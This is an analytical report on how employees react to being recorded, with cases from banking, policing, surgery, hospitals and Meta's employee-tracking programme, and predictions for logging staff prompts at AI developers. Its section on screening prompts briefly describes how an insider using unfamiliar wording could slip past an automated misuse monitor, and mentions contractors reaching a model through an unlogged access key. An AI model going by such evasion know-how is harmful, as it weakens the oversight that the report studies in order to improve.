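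A count of activity is even easier to game than a death rate. If a technology company ranked its engineers by how much they used AI, for example, an engineer could move up by having an agent do unnecessary tasks. This would not involve turning away a sick patient or breaking a speed limit, so the engineer would feel less guilty about it.

### Bankers who used their own phones

Moving off the record is harder to study because it leaves less evidence. The largest known case comes from Wall Street. US rules require securities firms to keep their staff's written business messages so that regulators can check them. Banks recorded company email and chat, but for years their employees also discussed business by text message and on private messaging apps.

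In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business admitted that its staff had done this widely. It paid $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, and the bank paid $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives. In September 2022 the SEC announced settlements totaling over $1.1 billion with 16 more firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America's securities arm. CFTC penalties added about $710 million.

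The SEC learned how common this practice was from messages that the firms collected for its investigation from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders. The banks' archives could not have shown it. The SEC found the practice at every level, including among supervisors and senior executives. At JPMorgan, managing directors responsible for enforcing the policy had broken it themselves. At Bank of America, according to the CFTC, the head of one trading desk had told traders to delete messages from their personal devices.

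Most of these people were probably not hiding fraud. The charges were for failing to keep records and supervise staff, and regulators did not generally claim that the missing messages concealed another offence. Clients sent texts, and a banker who insisted on moving to a recorded channel risked annoying them or answering late. But nobody can now check the messages that no one kept, so a few dishonest traders could have been among the thousands who used these channels for convenience.

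By early 2025 the SEC had settled with more than 100 firms for over $2 billion, and the CFTC had collected more than $1 billion. The firms paid nearly all of it, though some passed part of the cost on to the people involved. Morgan Stanley reportedly took amounts ranging from a few thousand dollars to more than $1 million from individual employees, depending on how many messages they had sent, how senior they were and whether they had ignored warnings.

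The SEC announced its last large group of settlements in January 2025, with twelve firms paying about $63 million. A week later Mark Uyeda became the agency's acting chairman. He and another commissioner, Hester Peirce, had argued the previous year that the SEC should rethink these cases, because even firms that tried hard seemed unable to comply fully. The agency brought no group of cases on that scale in the rest of 2025.

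The settlements establish that the practice was widespread but provide little evidence about which remedy works. A bank can ban private apps, supply a recorded app that clients will accept, or inspect phones, and firms did several of these at once under threat of large fines. If staff return to private channels now that the threat has receded, the archives will again miss most of it.

### Police officers and the record button

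A banker who wants to avoid the record has to switch to another communication channel, but a police officer with a body camera may only have to leave it off. Randomised trials of body cameras provide better evidence on this discretion than the bank cases do.

The first well-known trial of police body cameras took place in Rialto, California, in 2012 and 2013. The department assigned cameras to some shifts at random and told officers to record nearly every encounter with the public. Officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. But Rialto had only 54 front-line officers, and later trials did not reliably repeat the result.

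A team led by the criminologist Barak Ariel pooled ten trials of police body cameras from several countries and found no overall effect on the use of force. In 2016 the team divided the trials by whether officers had followed instructions to record throughout the shift and tell people about the camera. Force was 37% lower on shifts with cameras in trials where officers largely followed the instructions, but 71% higher where they chose when to record.

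One explanation is that officers who could choose when to record switched the camera on once an encounter was already going badly, and that this made a tense person angrier. But the researchers randomized only the cameras and not how officers used their discretion, so the officers who ignored the instructions may have worked in rougher places or under weaker supervisors. Cameras may also have prompted some officers to report force they would otherwise have left out, which would raise the count of reported force without any change in their conduct.

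In the largest American trial, researchers randomly assigned body cameras among 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC, and followed them for at least seven months. The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints by the public. Department policy required officers to record their encounters, and the amount of footage suggests that most of them did, so discretion over when to record is not an obvious explanation for the lack of effect.

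Officers in Washington may have had little room to improve, since the department had already reformed its rules on force after a federal investigation. Officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them, and may have behaved as if they were being recorded too. That would shrink the difference between the groups even if the cameras changed behavior. Officers may also have got used to the cameras, or doubted that anyone would watch the footage.

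A 2020 systematic review of 30 studies, led by the criminologist Cynthia Lum, found that police body cameras had no consistent effect on the use of force. Lum and her colleagues thought that limiting officers' discretion over recording might reduce force, but that the question needed more research. That seems right. Taking away the choice makes the record more complete, which matters to anyone investigating a complaint, but it does not guarantee better conduct.

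### What predicts each response

| Group | Pressure on pay or output | Control over what enters the record | Way round the record | Did managers do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers at small trucking firms | Strong, since pay depends on miles | Little, unless the device allows editing | Driving faster | Often the driver is the manager |
| Heart surgeons | Reputation and referrals | They choose which patients to accept | Declining the patient | Not clear |
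| Bankers | Clients and deals | Almost complete on their own phones | Personal phones | Yes, up to senior executives |
| Police with discretion over cameras | No obvious link | High | Leaving the camera off | Not clear |

Pressure on pay or output is the best predictor of gaming. Truck drivers and surgeons still had to produce results, so when a record closed off or penalised one way of doing that, they used another. A truck driver who had lost an hour, for example, could do little to make it up except drive faster. The same pressure can do good if people have an honest way to respond, as the restaurant servers did. Before an employer starts to record one part of a job, it can ask how staff will make up for lost pay or output, and whether that would be worse than the original problem.

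Surgeons and police officers could shape the record without falsifying an entry because they helped decide what was recorded. The evidence from surgery is stronger because researchers could follow patients whom no surgeon had chosen. The police trials suggest a similar effect of discretion but do not isolate it.

The best predictor of whether people move off the record is whether they have an easy alternative channel. Bankers already carried phones, and their clients preferred to use them, so the unrecorded channel was often more convenient than the recorded one. Truck drivers' hours were much harder to move off the record because the record was tied to the truck's engine, so drivers changed how they drove instead. This suggests that people who can't move off the record may game it if the underlying pressure remains.

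The evidence about managers comes mostly from the banks. When a supervisor texts her team about a deal, she shows them that the rule matters little, and she can hardly report them for replying. The effect of supervisors' example is hard to measure, because convenient phones and demanding clients also encouraged bankers to text. A bank where executives kept to recorded channels while their staff did not would be a useful comparison, but the settlements do not include one.

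None of these studies varied the four conditions separately, and the cases came to attention partly because something had gone wrong. Workplaces where people followed the rules attract fewer lawsuits and researchers. The conditions are therefore more useful for predicting how staff will get around a record than how many will do so.

The banks are the closest match for AI developers. Their staff were well paid, worked under deadlines and carried personal devices that did the same job as the recorded system, and many of the people who broke the rule had the authority to enforce it. The comparison is weaker on motive, because bankers had outside clients who gave them a reason to use private channels, and most AI researchers do not. Surgeons are a better comparison if a company scores researchers on recorded safety incidents. Researchers could lower their counts by avoiding the risky experiments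 that the company most needs careful people to run.

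## Why did Meta's staff fight the recording of their computers?

In April 2026, Meta began recording how its US employees used their computers. Unlike the bankers, who quietly evaded their employers' record-keeping, Meta's staff objected openly, and they won a limited right to pause the recording. Meta suspended the whole programme in June, after leaving the data accessible to everyone at the company.

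Meta was collecting training data for AI models, not looking for misconduct, and it was about to lay off a tenth of its staff. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that people at AI developers reject audits. It is better evidence of how they respond when they cannot refuse to be recorded and do not trust their employer to store the data safely.

### From rollout to suspension

Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and occasionally took a snapshot of the screen. According to Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on Meta's internal memos, the company wanted its models to get better at things people do easily, such as choosing from a dropdown menu.

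Employees soon asked whether they could opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Others worried that the tool would capture health or financial details from Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that they not check personal email at work. He was in effect recommending that staff move private matters to another device, which was the only way to keep them out of the record. Meta did not install the software in Europe, where privacy law is stricter.

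In May, employees circulated a petition against MCI. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that employees also put up flyers in at least five US offices on 12 May. Colleagues found them in meeting rooms, on vending machines and in restrooms. According to News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026), employees called Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" on the flyers, and in both the flyers and the petition they cited the US law that protects workers who organise for better conditions.

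A group of employees in Britain began a recruitment drive for the union United Tech and Allied Workers. Meta had not put MCI on their computers, so the recording alone cannot explain the drive, although MCI could capture messages they sent to American colleagues.

On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI model-building unit, told employees in a memo that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption. His team had also reduced the tool's drain on laptop batteries, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Opponents said these changes were not enough and that Meta should scrap the tool "entirely, immediately, forever".

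On 18 June someone at Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the data MCI had collected. Meta's first attempt to fix this failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. An employee filed a high-priority incident report, and on 22 June Meta announced that it was pausing the programme. Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), drawing on internal documents that Reuters reviewed, lists private conversations, full prompts and performance data among the exposed material.

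As of mid-September, Meta had neither restarted the programme nor cancelled it. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not explained how it used the data it already had, or whether it had trained a model on any of it.

### How many people signed

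Reports of the number of signatures on the petition range from 1,500 to nearly 20,000, but the larger number is a mistake. Futurism, citing Wired, reported that nearly 20,000 coworkers had seen one engineer's critical post on an internal forum. Boing Boing's *Meta is tracking its employees' every mouse click* (2026) changed this to a petition that "circulated to nearly 20,000 coworkers", and an automated summary of that article then described those coworkers as signatories.

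The other figures mostly fit a petition that kept gaining signatures. The BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished in early June gives more than 1,500, and Bansal gives over 1,600 two weeks later. GMX (2026) put the total at nearly 2,000 in late June, but the best available figure is the "more than 1,800" that Business Standard, drawing on Business Insider's reporting, still gave in September.

The petition's signers made up about 2.3% of the 78,865 people Meta employed before the layoffs. The share among US staff, whose computers Meta was recording, was probably higher. Many people signed with their names and job titles while the company was deciding whom to dismiss, so others who agreed with the petition may not have signed.

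### What the two sides argued

Meta's stated reason for the programme was plausible. An agent meant to operate ordinary software needs examples of people doing so, and few such examples exist. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted models to have. Meta had thousands of skilled people who produced such data every day.

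Meta promised to use the data only to train models and never to assess anyone's performance. It said it had safeguards for sensitive content, but did not specify what it would exclude. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff on 30 April that nobody was watching their computer activity, according to Common Dreams.

That assurance addressed the fear that managers would pry, but the petition had other complaints. Its text, as captured by reasonableklout in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, objects that Meta was taking the data without consent. It also alleges that some executives could opt out, which it treats as a sign that Meta's leaders had little confidence in their own safeguards.

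The two sides disagreed about whether Meta had checked the programme properly. According to the petition, employees who asked about privacy reviews never received a completed one. Bosworth said the project had passed a review of "the usual kind", and Kasriel later mentioned several layers of risk review. Both accounts could be true, since Meta may have done the reviews without showing them to staff. But reviews that staff couldn't read would do little to reassure those who already doubted the company.

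Staff warned in their petition that MCI would inevitably pick up data such as social security numbers and health information, and that collecting it created a risk of a breach. They cited the €91 million fine that Ireland's privacy regulator gave Meta in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text. They also cited an incident in March 2026 in which an employee followed an AI agent's faulty instructions and exposed sensitive user data.

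Meta's descriptions of the tool were also incomplete. Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), another Reuters report, says MCI drew on more than 200 apps and websites. MCI sent so much data that some people working from home used up their monthly internet allowance within days. Meta told staff it would separate the data from their identities, which meant it could not find or delete any one person's records. This separation would make it harder for a manager to look someone up, but the contents of a private conversation can still identify the people in it.

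One employee used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse MCI's log files and posted the results internally. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, so that MCI also received code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She also concluded that MCI stored all this unencrypted. Colleagues repeated the analysis and got the same result. A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss the details. Her post later disappeared, and Meta declined to say whether the company had removed it.

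Technical skill can help staff trust a record, but at Meta the people who checked it came away more worried.

The staff's other grievance was about jobs. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta was cutting about 8,000 jobs, planned more cuts for later in the year, and had made the use of AI a factor in performance reviews. Employees who thought MCI would succeed therefore had reason to fear that they were training their replacements.

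It is hard to tell which grievance mattered most. The petition's letter focuses on consent, privacy and security and does not mention the layoffs, but staff may have chosen the arguments most likely to persuade Meta rather than the ones they cared about most. A former employee quoted in Quartz (2026) described the tool as "just the latest way they're shoving AI down everyone's throat", which suggests that some people objected to MCI partly because they already resented having AI imposed on them.

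### What stopped the recording

The protest probably led to the June concessions. In April, Bosworth had ruled out any opt-out. After weeks of complaints, Kasriel acknowledged employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control in a memo. The concessions were small, though. An employee can pause the recording for 30 minutes before opening a tax form, but she is still recorded if she forgets. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* argues that Meta treated the opposition as a communication problem and still considered the tracking necessary.

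The data exposure was the immediate cause of the suspension. Meta had kept recording through more than eight weeks of opposition but stopped within days of discovering the fault, citing its investigation into data security.

The two causes overlap, however. Employees had been scrutinising the tool for weeks, which may have helped them notice the fault, and an employee filed the incident report. If the programme had been popular, Meta might also have kept it running while fixing the fault. The length of the suspension is another hint that the opposition mattered, because correcting access to a set of files should not take three months. But Meta may have been worried about regulators, or may have collected enough data.

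Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data. That is reassuring only if the company had kept a reliable record of who opened the MCI records, and it did not mention one. Such an audit trail would have benefited the employees whose data Meta had exposed.

### Training data or oversight?

Meta could let people pause MCI because a training set is still useful with gaps in it. A security log that staff could pause or opt out of would be nearly useless, since a thief would use either option to avoid being recorded. An employer would therefore have much stronger reasons to refuse these concessions on a system built to catch insiders, so staff who won them on training data would not necessarily win them again.

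In the petition, staff also asked only that Meta stop collecting computer-use data to train AI models, not that it remove its security software. If the employee's analysis of the log files was right, that software already had access to much of what MCI collected, yet it had not provoked a comparable protest. Staff may have accepted it because they saw a need for security, or they may not have known how much it recorded.

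The layoffs make the case harder to interpret. Nobody knows how the same people would have reacted to MCI at a company that was hiring, or to an ordinary access log at one that was dismissing a tenth of its workforce. The petition's signatories also included product designers, project managers and data centre engineers, so it reflects opinion across a large technology company more than opinion in a laboratory that trains frontier models.

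The evidence is stronger on compulsory recording. Meta settled the programme's terms before announcing it, refused any opt-out and left staff to discover the tool's scope for themselves. Airlines and pilots agreed on the use of flight data in almost the opposite way. Since Meta did not give some staff a choice and deny it to others, the case cannot show how much resistance a better process would have prevented. It does show that a promise not to use a record for discipline may not win over people who also object to having no say.

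Staff's trust in their employer to store recordings safely probably carries over to other kinds of record, because it doesn't depend on what the record is for. A log of prompts to an unreleased model could contain confidential research and private remarks, and leak in the same way. After such a leak, staff would have good reason to doubt the company's next promise to protect their data. One Meta employee wrote during the incident that the company had promised protection and "aggressive filtering", and that thousands of people had opened tax and medical information on their work computers.

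Meta's staff evidently had some bargaining power, too. They had no union contract and could not stop the mass layoffs under way as they protested, but they obtained changes to the recording within six weeks. In the same month, Meta reversed its decision to move roughly 6,500 engineers into AI training work. It told them it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

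### Reactions at other developers

At xAI, the dispute was over tracking the workers themselves. In July 2025, the company told some of the "tutors" who train its chatbot Grok to install the tracking program Hubstaff on their personal laptops if they had not yet received a company computer. People Matters' *Elon Musk xAI pushes staff to install surveillance software on personal laptops* reports internal dissent, privacy concerns and at least one resignation. Hubstaff can monitor screen activity, so its use was closer to ordinary oversight than MCI was. But having to install it on personal laptops was an obvious grievance in itself, and one reported resignation is not enough to tell how many people objected or quietly accepted the software.

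In early 2026 xAI offered employees $420 each for their tax returns, to help train Grok to handle taxes. Two months later it had not paid them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). Asking staff for data instead of taking it deals with the problem of consent, but employees left unpaid may be less willing to hand over their data next time.

The press does not seem to have reported any similar protest over the monitoring of coding agents at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic let employees opt out of its monitor, at least in early 2026, and only a small minority did. Its staff may well have accepted the monitoring because it checks the models, and they think such checks are important. They may also have complained internally, or not thought much about a system that rarely leads a human to read their words.

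## What should be expected when staff use of AI models is logged?

Hospitals usually let doctors and nurses open many more patient records than they need, so that they don't have to wait for permission in an emergency. The hospital logs every access instead, so it can find out later who looked up a neighbour or an ex-husband. An AI developer that lets researchers query an unreleased model freely also depends on finding misuse afterwards.

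### A warning on the same night

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested the effect of a hospital acting on its log. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical centre detected 444 medical staff opening the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night to say that it had identified them as having opened a record without a known work-related purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. It did not notify the other 225.

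By the end of July, 4 of the 219 people who got the email (2%) had done it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who did not get it (40%).

The hospital logged both groups in the same way, yet the 90 repeat offenders opened records improperly another 326 times, an average of 3.6 times each. A log that nobody acted on therefore did little to deter people who had already broken the rule. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so the difference between the groups came from the email and whatever staff thought might follow it.

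The email may have worked by showing staff that somebody was looking, and it may also have taught some of them the rule. The hospital banned employees from opening the records of relatives and coworkers without written permission, and a nurse checking on her sick brother might not have considered that a violation. In the group that got no email, 313 of the 326 repeat violations involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, so most of these people seem to have been following one person's case rather than browsing. If staff broke the rule because they didn't know it, better training might have worked as well as the email.

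The study covers one hospital and only people the software had already caught, so it cannot show how many others never looked because they knew about the log. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The paper is labelled "nonrandomized", but its text describes random selection, and the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Veeva, calls it a randomised trial. The methods section also mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from a different paper. These mistakes are a reason to doubt the precise figure of 95% effectiveness, but if the email had done nothing, only a very biased selection would have produced a gap between 2% and 40%.

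A survey at a Taiwanese medical centre fits the idea that people respond to their chance of getting caught. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, asked 303 staff how closely they thought the hospital monitored record access, how certain and how severe they thought punishment would be, and whether they intended to follow the privacy policy. Perceived monitoring predicted that intention most strongly (standardised coefficient 0.41), followed by the certainty of punishment (0.36). Severity was a much weaker predictor (0.16). Certainty predicted intention less strongly among staff who believed the hospital monitored them closely.

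This is much weaker evidence than the trial, because people only reported what they intended to do and nobody checked what they did. Conscientious employees may also assume that their hospital monitors access. Kuo and colleagues still advised hospitals to tell staff about the monitoring and keep it as unintrusive as possible.

### Finding 20 sessions in a million

The hospital could send its email the same night because software could easily check whether the person who opened a record was on the list of people treating the patient. There is no such list for prompts, because whether a question about a virus is misuse depends on the employee's job, what she has been asked to do and sometimes what she intends.

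Suppose that 5,000 employees have a million sessions a week with a company's internal models, and that 20 of those sessions are misuse. If reviewers read 0.1% of sessions at random, they read 1,000 a week. They have a 99.9% chance of missing each misuse session, so their chance of missing all 20 is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. That leaves about a 2% chance of seeing any misuse that week, and they would need about a year on average to find their first case.

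Now suppose software reads everything and catches 80% of misuse. It should find 16 of the 20 sessions, and the chance that it misses them all is 0.2²⁰, which is practically zero. But if it also flags 0.1% of innocent sessions, it sends reviewers about 1,000 of those every week.

The company could add another AI model to check the flags before a person sees them. The last row of the table assumes that this model throws out 95% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real cases.

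| Method | Sessions people read each week | Misuse sessions among them, on average | Share of what they read that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading of 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.002% |
| Software reads everything, people read its flags | 1,016 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Software reads everything, another model checks its flags | 64 | 14 | 22% |

For the same amount of reading, software finds 800 times as much misuse as random sampling. But it is nearly certain to find something only if its misses are unrelated to each other. If one engineer is behind all 20 sessions and knows a wording that the software does not recognise, the software may well miss every one. Random sampling selects sessions regardless of their wording, so a little of it is worth keeping, even though it would take years to show how much the software misses.

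At 200 sessions a week, each employee in this example would have about ten innocent sessions a year read by a colleague if people read every flag, or one every two years if another model checked the flags first. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on a few teams. When Anthropic searched its contractor platforms for dangerous content, most of what it flagged came from people doing their jobs. A researcher who tests safeguards against bioweapons might set off an alarm every day. Exempting researchers like her would save the reviewers a lot of time, but it would also make it harder to detect a malicious member of her team.

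An AI developer therefore can't copy the hospital's email. The hospital later confirmed that every access in the trial was a real breach, but if the company in the example automatically emailed everyone its software flagged, about 98% of the accusations would be false. The company would have to have a person read the session first, or ask the employee what she was doing instead of telling her she had broken a rule. Reading the session would delay the email, and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain after a delay, because Jiang and colleagues tested only emails sent the same night.

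### What a prompt gives away

A file-access log might show that a researcher opened her company's release plan at 21:40. A prompt log might show that she then asked a model whether releasing without the promised tests would be illegal, and how long her health insurance would last if she resigned.

In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account with friends, relatives or coworkers. They argue that a chat history differs from a record of clicks because it preserves "cognitive traces" of how someone framed a problem, what they tried and how they felt about it. These traces make the history more useful to a reader but also easier to misread. One user deleted her chats because some people might read them and think "she doesn't even know this".

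Prompts also contain a lot of private information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 47% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed had used it for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance. Those figures cover use in general, much of it presumably on personal accounts, but people seem to ask such questions on work accounts too. Lagonsin (2026), in *Employees use personal AI accounts for work, study finds*, reports that the vendor Harmonic Security analysed almost two million minutes of AI sessions and found that 46% of personal activity took place on plans that employers paid for. Harmonic has an interest in making the problem look large, but a company that tells staff to keep private matters off its models should still expect to log many of them.

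### Do people ask less when somebody might be reading?

The people Song and colleagues interviewed changed what they wrote because others could see it. Some became more formal or avoided sensitive subjects, and others deleted chats afterwards or used a temporary mode. A few opened their own free accounts for private questions. Some instead wrote for their audience, including one who polished their English before practising conversation with the chatbot, in case a co-user looked.

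They were right to expect that others would read their chats. Of the 36 people interviewed, 30 admitted looking at someone else's chats, in some cases after agreeing not to. Most were curious or wanted to learn from how others wrote their prompts. A security analyst has stricter rules than a flatmate and could lose their job, but may be just as curious about a colleague's chats. Companies that log prompts would benefit from also recording who reads them.

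This study was small, and its participants, some of whom were recruited through the researchers' contacts, shared accounts with people they knew. It shows which adjustments people make, but not how common those adjustments would be among employees whose employer can read their logs.

Larger studies of reading and searching online have found similar effects. In June 2013, newspapers revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In a 2016 law journal article, Penney compared traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", before and after the revelations. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth, from 2.8 million to 2.2 million, although reading the articles was legal.

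How long the effect appears to last depends on whether the article on Hamas is included, because fighting in Gaza sent huge numbers of readers to it in two of the months studied. Traffic dropped abruptly and then went on growing as before if the article is included, but kept declining after the drop if it is left out. Penney had no true control group, since the revelations reached everyone at once. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) also cites later research that found no consistent effect across Wikipedia's languages.

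Google searches changed less. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, the economist reports that US searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by about 5% after the revelations. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". She could not tell whether they had stopped searching or had switched to another search engine. Tucker and Alex Marthews conclude in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* that digital surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect, contrary to the common argument that people hardly react to it because it covers everyone and singles out nobody.

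*How we browse* (2021) is a limited counterexample to the idea that people change their behavior when they are recorded. Its participants installed a browser extension that recorded what they did, and their level of activity did not change significantly over two weeks. The researchers compared the first week with the second, on the theory that people would forget about the recording. They had no data from before the extension was installed, so they could not have detected a change that began on the first day and lasted.

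These results could all be true. A 5% fall in sensitive searches would barely change anyone's total browsing. Employees who know a company logs their prompts will probably use its models about as much as before, because they need them for their work, but leave out some of what they would otherwise have written.

Some of that caution would be good for the company, for example if staff stopped pasting customers' names into prompts. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers gave people a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that highlighted sensitive information before they sent a message, which encouraged them to protect it. Participants in a small related study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), said they had become more careful about what they typed, including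 one who now removed private details or made up false ones. But staff who remove the context of a request also make it harder for a reviewer to see that it was innocent.

### When the log becomes a report card

Making AI use visible can also lead people to use it badly. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to identify objects in blurred photographs. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI model's suggestion and could then switch to it. An evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched.

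In Almog's experiment, workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an evaluator switched to the AI's recommendation 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% for other workers. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. This happened even though all the workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge only how accurate they would be. Telling workers that the evaluator had heard about their good track record made no difference.

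Almog explains this with a threshold. The AI was right 85% of the time, so a worker who wants to be accurate should switch to its answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects the evaluator to think less of her for switching, she will switch only when the AI's advantage is larger. If she switches only when she is less than 75% sure, for example, she keeps answers she is 80% sure of, even though the AI's would more often be right. Conversely, a worker who expects a reward for using AI might accept its answer even when she is 90% sure of her own, which also lowers accuracy.

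Staff at an AI developer would more likely be under pressure to use AI too much. The best evidence of what happens under that pressure comes from a large Chinese medical-device company. It built an internal AI assistant that hardly anyone used, and in April 2025 it began requiring about 5,000 employees to send the assistant at least 200 queries a month. The penalty for repeatedly missing the target was a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. The company logged the full text of every query, and *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses those logs to examine how employees met the target.

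Many employees tried the assistant for the first time, as the company had hoped. But 12% of those who used it sent exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. Almost a third of the queries (31%) were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

In July the company's headquarters cut the target to 100, but local branches adopted the change at different times and some never did, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target reduced queries by about 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up around 90% of that reduction, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Sales staff, the only employees whose individual results the researchers could see, sold 7% more. They may have spent the saved time on customers.

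Headquarters made this decision because employees had complained that the target took too much time. It had not read what they were typing, although the company had a complete written record of staff gaming the target.

Researchers at a frontier developer use AI because it helps them, so they have less reason to inflate their usage than salespeople who never wanted the tool. But staff at technology companies also inflate their usage once they believe they are judged on it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon had to tell its engineers that using AI was not the goal in itself.

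The stakes can be higher than a small fine. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees who were about to lose their jobs sued the company. They allege that Meta used activity monitoring and dashboards of each person's AI use to help choose whom to dismiss (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). All 26 had taken protected leave, such as parental or medical leave, during which employees cannot build up a usage score. Meta denies the claims and says that people, not AI, made the decisions. No court has ruled, but the allegations alone could make employees elsewhere wonder how their own usage figures will be used.

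A company can also use old records to look for the source of a leak. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives a special version of ChatGPT a published news story, and the system suggests which internal files or channels contained the information and who could open them. The Decoder does not mention prompts, but a company could easily search those too. Anyone who had asked a model about the leaked document, for example to summarise it, would then be an obvious suspect, even if they had asked for ordinary reasons.

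### The chatbot on the other screen

Office workers can use their own chatbots, much as bankers who did not want to use recorded channels could use their own phones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people, which found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, while 42% used tools from their employer. Some 44% admitted breaking their organisation's rules on AI, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Fortune (2025) reports on an MIT study in which workers at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription.

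Logging caused none of this. Many of these people had no approved tool or found the public one better. The figures show only that employees are already used to an unlogged alternative.

Staff at AI developers have an unusual reason to stay on the logged system, because it has the strongest models. A researcher who switched to a public chatbot would get much worse help with a difficult training run, but equally good help with questions about her divorce or whether her employer's latest decision was legal. So staff are most likely to go off the logged system for personal questions, doubts about the company, and simple work that any model can do. Moving simple work is a security problem because it may send confidential code to another company's servers.

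Logging is less likely to push misuse elsewhere when someone wants an unreleased model's hacking skills, because public products don't offer them. That person would have to find an unlogged way into the same model, as Anthropic's contractors did when they obtained an access key.

### Four predictions

The percentages below are judgements about how likely each prediction is to hold at a frontier developer.

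| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear promptly and individually about a misuse session are less likely to misuse a model again | 80% | During a one-month delay before contact, people whose message is waiting repeat no more often than people who got theirs at once |
| Casual misuse hardly falls if staff know about the log but nobody ever follows up | 65% | Misuse drops by more than a quarter in teams with a newly announced log and stays down for six months, without any follow-up |
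| Some use moves to tools the company does not log | 90% | Network records and an anonymous survey show no extra use of outside chatbots in newly logged teams, compared with teams still waiting for the log |
| Staff write less candidly once they learn that the company uses the log for appraisal or to hunt for leaks | 80% for appraisal, 70% for leak hunts | The share of prompts that admit confusion, criticise the company or raise personal matters stays the same after staff find out |

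The estimate for prompt follow-up is 80% because the hospital trial's results agree with those of the restaurant study, in which theft fell after software began naming individual servers to their managers. Both involved fairly ordinary people doing something they knew, or could easily learn, was wrong. An engineer who tries an unfiltered model on a dare fits that description much better than a spy does. The main doubt is about false alarms, because staff might learn to ignore or resent the messages if most of them went to innocent people.

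The prediction about silent logging is less certain because the hospital trial began with people whom the log had already failed to deter. Knowing about the log may have kept hundreds of their colleagues from ever looking at a neighbour's record. A new log might also deter staff at an AI developer for a while, until they noticed that nobody had ever heard from a reviewer.

Some use will almost certainly move off the logged system, though this prediction gives little indication of how much. It would be surprising if more than a tenth of ordinary research work moved, because the internal models are so much better than the alternatives. The prediction about candour is based on evidence from people who hid things from flatmates and relatives, and from internet users who feared their government. An employer has more direct power over a person's life than a flatmate does. The figure is higher for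 appraisal because it affects everyone every year, while most employees will never have any connection to a leak.

A company could run these tests without having people read everyone's prompts. Gong and colleagues had an AI model sort queries by how relevant they were to work, and on a sample of 1,000 it agreed closely with the majority of three human readers. A similar classifier could count candid prompts by team and discard the names, although staff would have to trust the company to discard them.

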